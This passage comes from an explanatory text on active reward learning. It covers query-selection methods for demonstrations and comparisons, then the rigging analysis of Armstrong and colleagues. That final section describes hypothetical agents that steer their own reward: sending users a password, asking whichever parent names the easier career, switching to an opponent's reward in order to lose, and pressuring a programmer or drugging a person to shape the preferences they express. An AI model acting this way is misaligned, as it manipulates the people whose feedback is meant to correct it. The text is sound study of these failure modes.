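3. Find p(τᵢ | Eᵢ, s₀) by multiplying the action probabilities along the demonstration, each averaged over all the samples that share the labels Eᵢ. Find p(τᵢ | s₀) from all M samples.
4. Average log p(τᵢ | Eᵢ, s₀) − log p(τᵢ | s₀) over the M demonstrations.

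Step 3 is exact for single labels but approximate for longer demonstrations. It multiplies averages instead of averaging products, and the results differ because all the actions depend on the same unknown reward. The estimate also needs some samples to have identical sets of labels. If every set is different, the average in step 3 covers only one sample, and for a single action label the estimate equals the one for information gain about the reward. A grid with 100 states and four alternatives in each has 400 labels, so identical sets should be rare among a few hundred samples early in learning.

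In the example with s₀ and s₁, the rules give the following scores for a single label, with entropies and information gains in bits. Only the first rule selects the wrong state to query.

| Rule | s₀ (best action unknown) | s₁ (best action known) | Asks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | 0.860 | 1.0 | s₁ |
| Generalized binary search (lowest W) | 0.82 | 1 | s₀ |
| 95% value at risk | 1 | 0 | s₀ |
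| Action entropy | 1.0 | 0.002 | s₀ |
| Information gain about the reward | 0.085 | 0.0001 | s₀ |
| PAC-EIG | 0.046 | 0 | s₀ |

PAC-EIG gives a mistake the same weight regardless of how often the apprentice visits the state where it occurs. A weighted version multiplies the immediate regret in each state by the apprentice's expected discounted number of visits to that state, then compares the result with the threshold.

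### What the PAC guarantee is worth

Bajgar and colleagues prove two theorems about PAC-EIG. They first show that some state offers at least a fixed minimum of information as long as no policy meets the PAC condition. Their proof starts with a policy's regret, which is the sum of its immediate regrets weighted by discounted visits that total 1/(1 − γ). If the regret is at least ε, the immediate regret must be at least (1 − γ)ε in some state. The agent believes the regret is at least ε with probability above δ, so at least one of the |S| states must have an immediate regret that large with probability at least δ/|S|.

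In that state, the apprentice's action might be clearly worse than some alternative. It might also be optimal, with probability at least 1/|A|, because during learning the apprentice always takes the action most likely to be best. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses the alternative more often than the apprentice's action in the first case but not in the second, so watching the expert provides evidence about which case is true.

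The second theorem divides the total by the minimum. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about the labels and loses at least the guaranteed amount per query on average, so the expected number of queries before it meets the PAC condition is at most

4 log(3) |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ |S|² / (δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²).

For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the exponent is −0.04 and the last bracket is 0.0392, which gives a bound of 1.48 × 10¹² queries. An expert who answered one query a second would need about 47,000 years. The experiment on a 10 × 10 grid used the same β, γ, ε and δ but five actions, which raises the bound to 9.1 × 10¹² queries. The weighted version of PAC-EIG met the condition there by about the 50th query.

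The expert's noise accounts for only part of the gap. With a perfectly rational expert, the bound for four actions is still 2.3 billion queries, even though 100 labels, one per state, would determine the best policy. Most of the excess comes from assuming the least informative case at every step of the proof. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight.

The theorems show that PAC-EIG cannot get stuck the way action entropy does in the jail, and that the number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the environment, but they do not show that PAC-EIG chooses queries well. An agent that queried random states would pick the most informative of the 100 states once in 100 queries on average, so the same argument guarantees that it will also finish, with a bound 100 times as large. The guarantee is also about regret under the agent's own posterior, so if the prior or β is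 wrong, the agent can be confident that its regret is small when it is not.

### The gridworld experiments

Finding out which rule works best therefore requires experiments. Bajgar and colleagues compared the rules on three types of gridworld, with 16 random instances of each.

In the grid with the jail, the expert answered each query with a whole demonstration. Under the action-entropy rule, the learner asked only about the jail and learned nothing. It found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 instances when it chose queries by either kind of information gain.

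The 10 × 10 grids had an independent random reward in every state and only two possible starting states, and each query gave one action label. Weighted PAC-EIG did much better than the other rules and brought the apprentice's true regret to zero by about the 50th query. Unweighted PAC-EIG did about as well as ActiveVaR and information gain about the reward. These three score all states without regard to how often the apprentice visits them, and Bajgar and colleagues attribute weighted PAC-EIG's advantage to its weighting. The theorems cover only the unweighted version.

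The weighting had less to exclude on 8 × 8 grids where the apprentice could start anywhere and the expert was noisier (β = 2). On these grids, both kinds of information gain beat the entropy rules and random queries, but ActiveVaR roughly matched them on regret and on uncertainty about the reward. The rule aimed at the reward and the one aimed at regret also did about equally well on both measures. The action-entropy rule stopped improving after about 50 queries because it kept querying states where several actions are almost equally good.

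ActiveVaR is still a reasonable choice for single labels when every state matters, and it does not require estimating information gain. Bajgar and colleagues did not test it with whole demonstrations. Their experts were all simulated and followed the Boltzmann model exactly, with the same β that the agent assumed.

### Asking only when the risk is too high

These rules rank the possible queries, and some also determine when to stop, but none weighs a query's benefit against the penalty for asking it. In *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012) make that comparison for an agent that is already acting and can ask an expert what to do next. Their agent is uncertain about transitions as well as rewards and may not observe the state directly. For example, a robot taking spoken requests has to guess what the user wants, and can ask whether it should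 go to the coffee machine.

The agent calculates the Bayes risk of each action, which is its expected loss compared with the best action in each possible environment M:

risk(a) = E[max Q(a′) − Q(a)],

where the Q-values are those of M, the maximum is over actions a′, and the expectation is over the agent's posterior. If even the least risky action has a risk above the query cost c, the agent asks. Otherwise it takes that action. The lowest risk equals the value of perfect information about the present choice, so this is the comparison from the earlier sections applied to a single decision.

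One advantage of asking an expert is safety. The expert's recommendation implies that the other actions are no better, so the agent can learn about a serious mistake without making it, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has to make the mistake and receive the penalty first.

The rule assumes, however, that the agent's uncertainty about the environment will disappear at the next step, so it doesn't count how an answer would improve later decisions. In s₀ from the two-state example, the lowest risk is 0.09, so at a query cost of 0.5 the agent never asks, even if it will return to s₀ 1,000 times and lose 90 in total. Krueger and colleagues' value-of-information rule avoids this error because it counts the remaining episodes.

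## Choosing which behaviours to have compared

People can often judge how well a task was done even if they could not demonstrate it. Steering a robot arm with seven joints takes practice, but almost anyone can watch two recordings of the arm carrying a cup of coffee and pick the better one. In a comparison query, the agent shows a person two trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions, and asks which is better. The answer carries at most one bit of information, so an agent that chooses pairs poorly needs many answers.

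### What one answer teaches

To update on an answer, the agent needs the probability of that answer under each possible reward function. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))),

where R(A) is the total reward along A and β measures how reliably the person picks the better trajectory. This is the Boltzmann-rational expert again, choosing between two trajectories instead of between actions.

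Much of the work on robots models the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(A) = w · φ(A), where φ(A) is the sum of the features along A and w is the unknown vector of weights. The probability then depends only on w · (φ(A) − φ(B)), so estimating w becomes a logistic regression on feature differences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. Any feature with the same total in both trajectories cancels. In Late Fork, two complete episodes always share the corridor, so comparing them gives information only about the fork.

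Suppose a robot can carry coffee quickly or keep well clear of a person. Trajectory A scores 1 for speed and 0 for clearance, and B scores 0 and 1. The agent assigns equal prior probability to three candidate weight vectors and uses β = 1. The person picks A.

| Weights (speed, clearance) | Prior | Reward of A minus reward of B | Probability of picking A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.33 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
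| (1, 1) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| (0, 2) | 0.33 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The probability of the candidate that weights both features equally doesn't change, because this answer was as likely under that candidate as under the agent's prior. A quarter of the total probability moves from one of the remaining candidates to the other.

### Comparisons that test policies

An early Bayesian method skipped the reward altogether. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, kept a posterior over policies. Their agent shows an expert two short trajectories from the same state, and the expert picks the one closer to what they would have done. If θ is the expert's policy, the probability of picking A is

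Φ((d(B, θ) − d(A, θ)) / σ),

where d(A, θ) is the average distance between A and the trajectories θ would produce from that state, σ is the noise in the expert's judgement, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In the first of their two query rules, query by disagreement, the agent draws two policies from its posterior, runs both from a possible starting state, and shows the results only if they differ enough. The threshold is set so that an expert who followed one of the two policies would pick its trajectory roughly 95% of the time. The second rule scores many candidate pairs by how much the answer should change the posterior, adding up |new probability − old probability| over all policies and averaging over the possible answers. For the three weight vectors above, this score is 0.51.

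Wilson and colleagues found on four benchmark problems that choosing queries actively could be substantially more efficient than choosing them at random. A drawback of their distance measure is that if the expert would walk round the left of a table, the model rates an equally good route round the right as poor.

### Volume removal and its failure

Researchers then turned to rewards. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for learning from comparisons, credits Sadigh and colleagues with proposing volume removal for rewards that are linear in trajectory features. After each answer, the agent multiplies the probability of every candidate w by the likelihood of that answer under w. The products add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. In the coffee example they add up to 0.5, so the answer removes half the volume. The agent then rescales the products to add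 up to 1.

If P(q) is the agent's overall probability of answer q, the expected volume removed is

Σ P(q)(1 − P(q)).

With two possible answers, this is largest when the agent thinks both are equally likely. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Asking Easy Questions* that the agent can always achieve this by showing the same trajectory twice. Every candidate then gives each answer probability 0.5, so the answer removes half the volume. But it halves the weight of every candidate, so rescaling restores the prior exactly and the agent learns nothing.

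Volume removal had still worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect optimisation, since the search for the highest-scoring pair usually stops before it reaches the useless one.

### Questions a person can answer

Their replacement is the mutual information between the answer q and the weights:

I(w; q) = H(q) − E[H(q | w)].

As in the jail example, the second term subtracts the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the weights. Here, that randomness is high when the person finds the two options about equally good. For the coffee comparison, the terms are 1 and 0.68 bits, so the answer is worth 0.32 bits. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 and the answer is worth nothing. The agent estimates both terms from samples of w, which takes about as much computation as volume removal.

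Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that must learn how fast a person wants it to move and assigns equal probability to every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. Suppose the person's reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from their ideal. This comparison then yields 0.007 bits of information. Comparing 2 with 8 also removes half the volume, but it yields 0.76 bits, about a hundred times as much.

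In simulations, the agent learned the reward faster with mutual information than with volume removal, and people who worked with a real robot arm found the mutual information questions easier. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage in simulation whether or not the person could answer "About Equal", although allowing that answer helped volume removal a great deal.

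The agent picks each question without planning for later ones. This approach failed with arm B, where one observation was worth nothing but two were worth something. It works better for learning w, because a further answer is expected to add less information the more answers the agent already has. Bıyık and colleagues use this property to prove that the agent collects a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence of questions if it may ask log(1/ε) times as many questions. Three times as many are enough to collect 95% of the information.

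They also give each question Q a cost c(Q) and prove that the agent should stop when I(w; q) − c(Q) is negative for every question. This is one of the few stopping rules for comparisons that take the query cost into account, but it requires the designer to express that cost in bits. The rule then gives each bit of information about the reward the same weight, whether or not that information can affect the policy.

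### Asking only what separates plausible policies

Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), the method that Lindner and colleagues illustrated with the food-collecting robot, removes that defect. The agent first uses posterior sampling repeatedly to build a set of plausibly optimal policies. It then compares their uncertain returns, written G(π) for policy π, in two steps:

1. It finds the two policies π₁ and π₂ in the set for which the entropy of G(π₁) − G(π₂) is highest.
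2. It asks the question with the most expected information about G(π₁) − G(π₂).

With a Gaussian process belief, the difference in returns is normally distributed, so the agent only has to compare variances, which it can compute exactly. In step 1, it picks the pair whose difference has the highest variance, and in step 2, it picks the question that would leave the lowest variance.

Suppose one route collects a cherry and an apple, and the other collects a cherry and some corn. The agent has independent beliefs about the foods' rewards, with variance 4 for the cherry and 1 each for the apple and the corn, and a person's rating has noise variance 1. An agent that tries to learn as much as possible about the rewards asks about the cherry, because that rating yields 1.16 bits, compared with 0.5 for the apple. But both routes collect a cherry, so the rating doesn't help the agent choose between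 them. The difference between the routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's, which still has variance 2. Asking about the apple lowers that variance to 1.5. If the person can compare the apple with the corn directly, and the agent treats the answer as a measurement of the difference with the same noise, the variance falls to 0.67.

Lindner and colleagues considered seeking information about which policy is optimal instead, but rejected the idea because the agent would have to keep a probability for every possible policy and would use questions to distinguish policies with nearly equal returns. Seeking information about the difference in returns avoids both problems, as long as the candidates include an optimal policy.

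In simulated tests that included driving and continuous control, IDRL performed as well as or better than earlier methods with significantly fewer queries. Updating the candidate set requires solving a planning problem for every sampled reward function, so in the experiments the agent updated the set only at intervals and started each update from the previous policies.

### Sampling rewards without planning

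The agent can update its belief without planning when the evidence is a comparison instead of a demonstration. The person judges only what the two recordings contain, so the agent can find the likelihood of the answer by adding up the proposed rewards along each recording.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) built Bayesian REX on this in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. It starts with recordings of someone playing an Atari game and a list of which recordings are better than others. It trains a neural network to turn screen images into a short list of features, then freezes all but the last layer, so that the reward is again w · φ. It adds up each recording's features once and stores the totals, so each step of a random walk through values of w, like PolicyWalk's through reward functions, needs only a few multiplications.

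Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples from the posterior in 5 minutes on a laptop. After sampling, the agent still has to train a policy, but only once.

Policies trained this way did as well as or better than those from leading methods that estimate a single reward function. The agent can also use the samples to estimate how badly a policy might do, by computing the policy's return under each sampled reward and taking a low percentile as a lower bound. Brown, Coleman and colleagues present evidence that such bounds can expose policies that exploit errors in the learned reward instead of playing well. However, the samples differ only in the last layer, so they do not capture uncertainty about whether the frozen features are the right ones.

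Bayesian REX makes no queries of its own, since the rankings come with the recordings.

### Neural reward models and the gain over random pairs

To choose queries for a neural network whose weights can all change, the agent needs a belief about every weight and must revise it after each answer. With 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, a network has 5,377 weights, and a normal distribution over them has a covariance matrix with 29 million entries. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, shrink the problem with a method they call PreferenceEKF:

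1. Train the network briefly on a small set of comparisons and record how its weights move.
2. Find the 200 directions that best describe this movement. From then on, the weights may change only along them, so the covariance matrix needs only 40,000 entries.
3. Start with a normal belief about the position along these directions. After each answer, treat the Bradley–Terry probability as locally linear and update the mean and covariance in a single step. This is an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements.
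4. Draw 100 networks from the belief, estimate the mutual information for each candidate pair, and ask about the best one.

Step 3 uses only the latest answer, whereas the four methods that Zhou and Biyik compared with PreferenceEKF retrained on all the earlier ones. PreferenceEKF was about 5 times as fast as an ensemble of five separately trained networks and over 40 times as fast as a method that samples the last layer. They tested it on 12 simulated tasks, such as running, twirling a pen and navigating a maze, with 60 queries per task. Averaged over the tasks, it predicted held-out answers at least as well as each of the other methods.

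PreferenceEKF also matched or beat the rival methods with random pairs, so its advantage did not depend entirely on how queries were chosen. Mutual information was the only acquisition function that did at least as well as random pairs with all five methods. Two common alternatives, choosing the pair on which the sampled networks disagree most and choosing the pair whose answer is least predictable, each did worse than random pairs with at least one method.

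A better fit to the answers also did not clearly lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all five active methods led to similar returns, equal to or slightly below those from the true rewards. Nearly all the answers in these tests came from a program that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. When the answers came from a crowd of real people, whose tastes differ, none of the methods predicted well. PreferenceEKF uses a single normal distribution, which suits one person's preferences. Zhou and Biyik also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models.

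### Choosing pairs for language models

Companies that train language models on human preferences must instead choose from a large pool of prompts, each with two responses, which pairs of responses to send to people for labelling. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim to identify the better response in every pair in the pool with probability at least 1 − δ. They use confidence intervals instead of a prior, and model the difference in reward between two responses as z · θ, where z is the difference in their features.

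Many earlier methods choose pairs by how uncertain the estimated difference is, and ignore how far the estimate is from zero. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule uses both. It picks the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − size of the estimated difference.

A negative value means that the interval excludes zero, so the agent already knows which response is better. Take three pairs:

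| Pair | Estimated difference | Half-width of interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The greedy rule picks pair 2. A method based only on width would pick pair 1, where the answer is already clear, while uncertainty sampling, which selects only for near-ties, would pick pair 3, where little uncertainty is left to remove.

The greedy rule can need far fewer labels. Suppose there are 100 pairs with unrelated features, 99 of them with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. Zhao and Jun show that, ignoring constants and logarithms, spreading labels by width takes 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, because every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs. The greedy rule takes 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

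This emphasis on near-ties can be compatible with the advice to ask easy questions. Two responses can be nearly tied because they are almost identical, or because one is much clearer and the other much more accurate. In the first case, z is close to zero, so the interval is narrow and the greedy rule does not choose the pair. In the second, the answer shows how the person trades clarity against accuracy.

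Half of the 200 labels in the example still go to one pair for which a wrong choice would lose only 0.1. Guessing between the two would lose 0.05 on average per use, so if each label counts as a loss of 1 on the same scale, the 100 labels are worth collecting only if the choice will be made more than about 2,000 times. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank responses finely, not just pick a winner, but their objective does not balance that precision against the burden of labelling.

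#### What the guarantee promises

For a second, more elaborate algorithm, they prove a bound on the number of labels that depends on the difficulty of the particular pool, which they describe as the first of its kind for this problem. Its leading term is proportional, apart from logarithms, to

ρ = min max V(z) / (z · θ)².

The minimum is over ways of dividing the labels among the pairs, and the maximum is over pairs. V(z) divided by the number of labels is roughly the variance of the estimated difference for pair z. They also prove that any method with the same reliability needs at least about 8κρ log(1/2.4δ) labels on average, where κ depends on the largest true reward difference B. The factor 8κ is 0.84 for B = 2 but only 0.05 for B = 5, so the two bounds are close only when no pair has a large reward difference.

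The other terms of the upper bound are much less encouraging, because the algorithm begins with a warm-up phase whose length grows with the square of the number of features. With 768 features, the number *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives for the smallest GPT-2, the warm-up formula requires over 800 million labels. In their synthetic tests, Zhao and Jun used a practical version whose warm-up takes only five labels per feature.

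#### Tests on real preference data

They tested the greedy rule on a public collection of human preferences from Anthropic, using features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model. They added labels in batches of 50 and averaged each result over 50 runs. The rule's selections led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than random selection and four other methods did. D-optimal design, which selects comparisons to reduce overall uncertainty, did well early and then stalled, but uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up.

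In a second test, each reward model picked the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models were used to evaluate the choices. The greedy rule did better under both than every alternative, including random selection. But some of the confidence intervals included zero, and the evaluation relied on models. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model would improve a language model trained on it.

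### When the belief points the questions the wrong way

All these rules use the agent's belief to locate its uncertainty. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) recommends that an agent with access to both demonstrations and comparisons update on the demonstrations before choosing comparisons. Otherwise it may ask about things that a demonstration would have settled. However, a person demonstrating a task rarely attends to everything at once. Someone who steers a robot arm carefully around a laptop may forget to keep it away from people, and the agent then concludes that distance from people does not matter.

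An agent that is confident that a feature has little effect on the reward will rarely ask about it. Suppose two trajectories differ only in their distance from a person, by 1 unit. If the agent's belief about the weight on distance is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it expects to gain about 0.13 bits of information from the comparison. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it expects to gain 0.002 bits, even if the true weight is large.

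Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the agent's belief about the reward before asking for comparisons. Their program sorts the features into three groups, using variation in the demonstrations to find those the person neglected and a language model to find those irrelevant to the task. It fits a normal distribution to the posterior after the demonstrations, then leaves the belief about well-taught features unchanged, flattens the belief about neglected ones, and moves the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. The agent still chooses comparisons by mutual information, with no change to the acquisition function, but they now concentrate on the neglected features.

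In simulations of an arm carrying a kitchen utensil or a cup of coffee, each agent started from 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two features. Correcting the belief raised the reward of the agent's highest-rated trajectories by 13.0% after 5 comparisons and 11.3% after 10, compared with using mutual information on the uncorrected belief. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 comparisons. An agent that kept the uncorrected belief but chose questions only to learn about the neglected features also learned more slowly than the corrected agent, so better-targeted questions did not make up for the misleading belief.

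Merker and colleagues also had the agent tell people which feature it was unsure about. In a study with 12 participants, the corrected belief and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The explanations made questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer them. Some wanted to balance all the features themselves, and the simulations suggest this was reasonable. When only one feature had been neglected, agents that kept directing attention to it improved at first and then got worse, because the answers didn't show how to weigh it against the others. In the study, the agent also received the correct list of neglected features. In practice it has to infer this list, and if it includes a well-taught feature by mistake, it loses what the demonstrations taught about that feature.

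Mutual information can also favour a comparison that the agent is unable to produce. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, study assistive devices such as exoskeletons, where a person has to try a setting before anyone knows its effect on, say, their energy use. The most informative comparison might be between two levels of effort that no setting reliably produces. Their agent therefore learns how settings affect the person and, at the same time, which effects the person prefers. It scores each setting by how much one trial should reduce its uncertainty about preferences across other promising settings. With 30 simulated users, it learned preferences from significantly fewer trials than agents that used mutual information about the reward alone.

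## When the agent can influence what it learns about the reward

The agents in the preceding sections treat the answer to each query as evidence about a reward function that is already fixed. This assumption fails if the agent can influence the answer and then takes it as final. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a program that earns a reward for admitting authorised users to the private part of a forum, and recognises them by a password. If the program can send users only a fixed request for the password, it can learn from their replies who is authorised. But if it can send any message, it can send them the password, and then everyone who types it back counts as authorised.

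*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In their model, the agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. The complete record is a history h. An environment μ here specifies only the probabilities of the observations, and the agent has a prior ξ over environments. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history. A learning process ρ assigns each reward function a probability P(R | h, ρ) once the history is complete. This definition is broad enough to include "adopt whatever reward function the agent writes down" as a learning process.

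The agent values a policy π by the reward functions it will end up with:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π, ξ) Σ P(R | h, ρ) R(h),

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The agent can raise this value by earning more under a given reward function, as its designer intended, or by steering towards histories after which an easier reward function applies.

A process is unriggable if the agent can't do the second on average. Let R̄(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) R be the average reward function after history h. The process is unriggable if

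Σ P(h | π, ξ) R̄(h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point in the episode. Otherwise it is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward function, or at least its probability. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives a distribution over reward functions for each environment, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ),

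where the sum runs over environments. The last factor is the ordinary posterior, so the agent learns about its reward only by learning which environment it is in.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent's policy affects what evidence it sees, but a posterior averaged over all the evidence the agent might see always equals the prior. Averaging the formula above over histories therefore gives Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | ξ), which does not depend on the policy.

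### Asking one of two parents

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child choosing a career. The agent can ask its mother or its father, and the answer is either "banker" or "doctor". The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1, whichever parent the agent asks. Now suppose the agent knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both functions.

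| | Under the banker's reward function | Under the doctor's reward function | If the answer defines the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

If the answer defines the reward, the agent asks its mother. This choice is strictly dominated, since asking the father gives 1 more unit of reward under either reward function. The agent asks its mother anyway because it scores the two options by different reward functions.

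An agent with an unriggable learning process never prefers a dominated policy of this kind. For a riggable process, Armstrong and colleagues prove that some reassignment of the reward functions makes the best policy strictly dominated. This need not happen with the rewards the agent actually has. Without the penalty for asking the mother, the process in the example is still riggable, but neither choice dominates the other.

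Now suppose that one of the two careers is right for the agent, with probability 0.5 each, and the parents' answers are only evidence of which one. If the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" whichever career is right, their answers carry no information. The agent's expected reward is 5.5 if it asks its father and 4.5 if it asks its mother, so it asks its father and avoids the penalty.

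The same holds when the answers are informative but biased. Suppose the mother says "banker" with probability 0.9 if that is the right career and 0.6 if it is not, and the father favours "doctor" to the same degree.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of hearing "banker" | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability that banker is right, after "banker" | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Probability that banker is right, after "doctor" | 0.2 | 0.4 |
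| Average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward if the answer defines the reward | 7.75 | 3.25 |
| Expected reward if the answer is evidence | 5.5 | 5.5 |

These rewards do not include the penalty. The Bayesian agent discounts an answer it expected to hear, which exactly offsets the bias. The agent may still prefer to ask one parent because the answer would improve a later choice, but not because that parent is more likely to name the easy career.

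### When unriggable means uninfluenceable

The converse holds only under a condition. Suppose the answer again defines the reward, and the agent gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of answers. Each parent then says "banker" with probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the reward function depends on which one the agent asks.

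Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart if the set of environments is large enough, as the set of all deterministic environments always is. The counterpart has the same observation probabilities and the same average reward function after each history, so the same policies are optimal, but its individual reward functions can be odd. In the parents example, where the original reward functions are B for banker and D for doctor, the counterpart gives 1.5B − 0.5D if both parents say "banker", 0.5B + 0.5D if they disagree, and 1.5D − 0.5B if both say "doctor". An agent that hears "banker" from its mother averages the first two and gets B. Because the equivalence concerns averages, it does not imply that the parents' answers report a career that was right all along.

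An agent can also manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether the agent will play chess as white or black, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that gives it the opponent's reward function instead. White's reward function has probability 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent takes the action because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), compares an unriggable process to a medical treatment with no average effect, and an uninfluenceable one to a treatment with no effect on any patient.

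*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that the balance in such cases is also fragile. If the agent finds its mother's diary and learns that she will say "banker", asking her is certain to yield the banker's reward function, while asking its father yields it with probability 1/2, so the process has become riggable. If one underlying fact determined both answers, the diary would change what the agent expects from each parent equally.

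### Learning what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy π, and the agent learns which reward function it would have ended up with under that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

In their example, an agent is told to maximise the reward function that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write one itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximise the function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

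One experiment compares a standard agent with a counterfactual agent on a 4 × 3 grid. Money one step north is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 under the doctor's. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and every step costs 0.1. The standard agent weights both reward functions equally until it hears an answer from a parent, then adopts that answer. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its reward function is the one she would name.

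| What the agent believes about the answers | Standard agent's behaviour | Return it expects | Return by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
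| Parents agree, either career equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent asks a question whose answer it already knows, and loses 0.4 under either reward function. In the second row, it avoids the question because any answer would leave it with the harder reward. The loss in the third row depends on the researchers' choice to count the mother's answer as correct, and if they had counted the father's instead, the standard agent would lose nothing.

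The remedy leaves the designer with the difficult task of choosing the default policy and defining what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process therefore has to be right before it starts, and this loses much of the benefit of having a person correct the agent's mistakes.

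### Which Bayesian learners qualify

The learners in the preceding sections that keep an exact posterior over a fixed reward function are uninfluenceable by construction. The reward function is part of the environment, so observing a reward, a demonstration or a comparison changes only the probability the learner assigns to each possible environment. The same is true of assistance games, in which a person knows the reward function and a machine helps maximise it while inferring it from the person's actions. For example, *AssistanceZero* (2025) draws the reward parameters once, before the game starts, from a fixed distribution over about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

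A prior and an update rule are not enough for a proper learning process. Armstrong's example is an agent that gives "cake" and "death" equal probability and updates on what its programmer says. If the agent can pressure the programmer, it chooses its own reward, even though its updating looks Bayesian. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion post to the paper, gives a less obvious case with two guards, one of whom always lies. An agent that immediately asks a guard at random and believes the answer has a proper learning process, although it may learn the wrong thing. The process is not proper if the agent first works out which guard is truthful and commits to that guard's answer, because it can then delay the question or force the guard to give the easier answer.

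The post adds that combining Bayesian updating with function approximation may also be exploitable. In an earlier section, the program that recorded unseen rewards as zeros broke the rule because its faulty update let the agent predictably lower its estimate of a reward by not querying. Many practical methods only approximate the posterior, so the guarantee does not automatically cover them. The acquisition functions for demonstrations and comparisons at least give the agent no direct reason to exploit such errors to reach an easier reward, since they score information or possible regret rather than the return the agent expects after the answer.

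### When the model of the person is wrong

Even an exact posterior depends on a likelihood, which specifies how the person would answer under each reward function. In assistance games, this likelihood comes from the human's policy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what an action reveals depends on the entire policy, including what the person would have done in other cases.

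Suppose the agent believes that each parent names the right career with probability 0.9, when in fact they have the biases in the table above. It expects its probability for banker to average 0.5 after either question. The actual average over many such agents would be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 after asking the mother and 0.3 after asking the father. The agent doesn't foresee that its choice of parent shifts the result, so it has no incentive to exploit the shift.

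Armstrong and Rohin Shah discussed whether this is reassuring in the comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*. Shah considers an agent that plays an assistance game optimally but wrongly assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational. It might give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, see them ask for more, and conclude that they do. Shah thinks this agent has learned something false and acted on it, but has not rigged anything. He thinks rigging arises when designers train the part that acts but not the part that estimates the reward, so that the first gains information the second lacks. Armstrong replies that an agent able to predict the request for more heroin would count it in advance as a reason to supply the drug.

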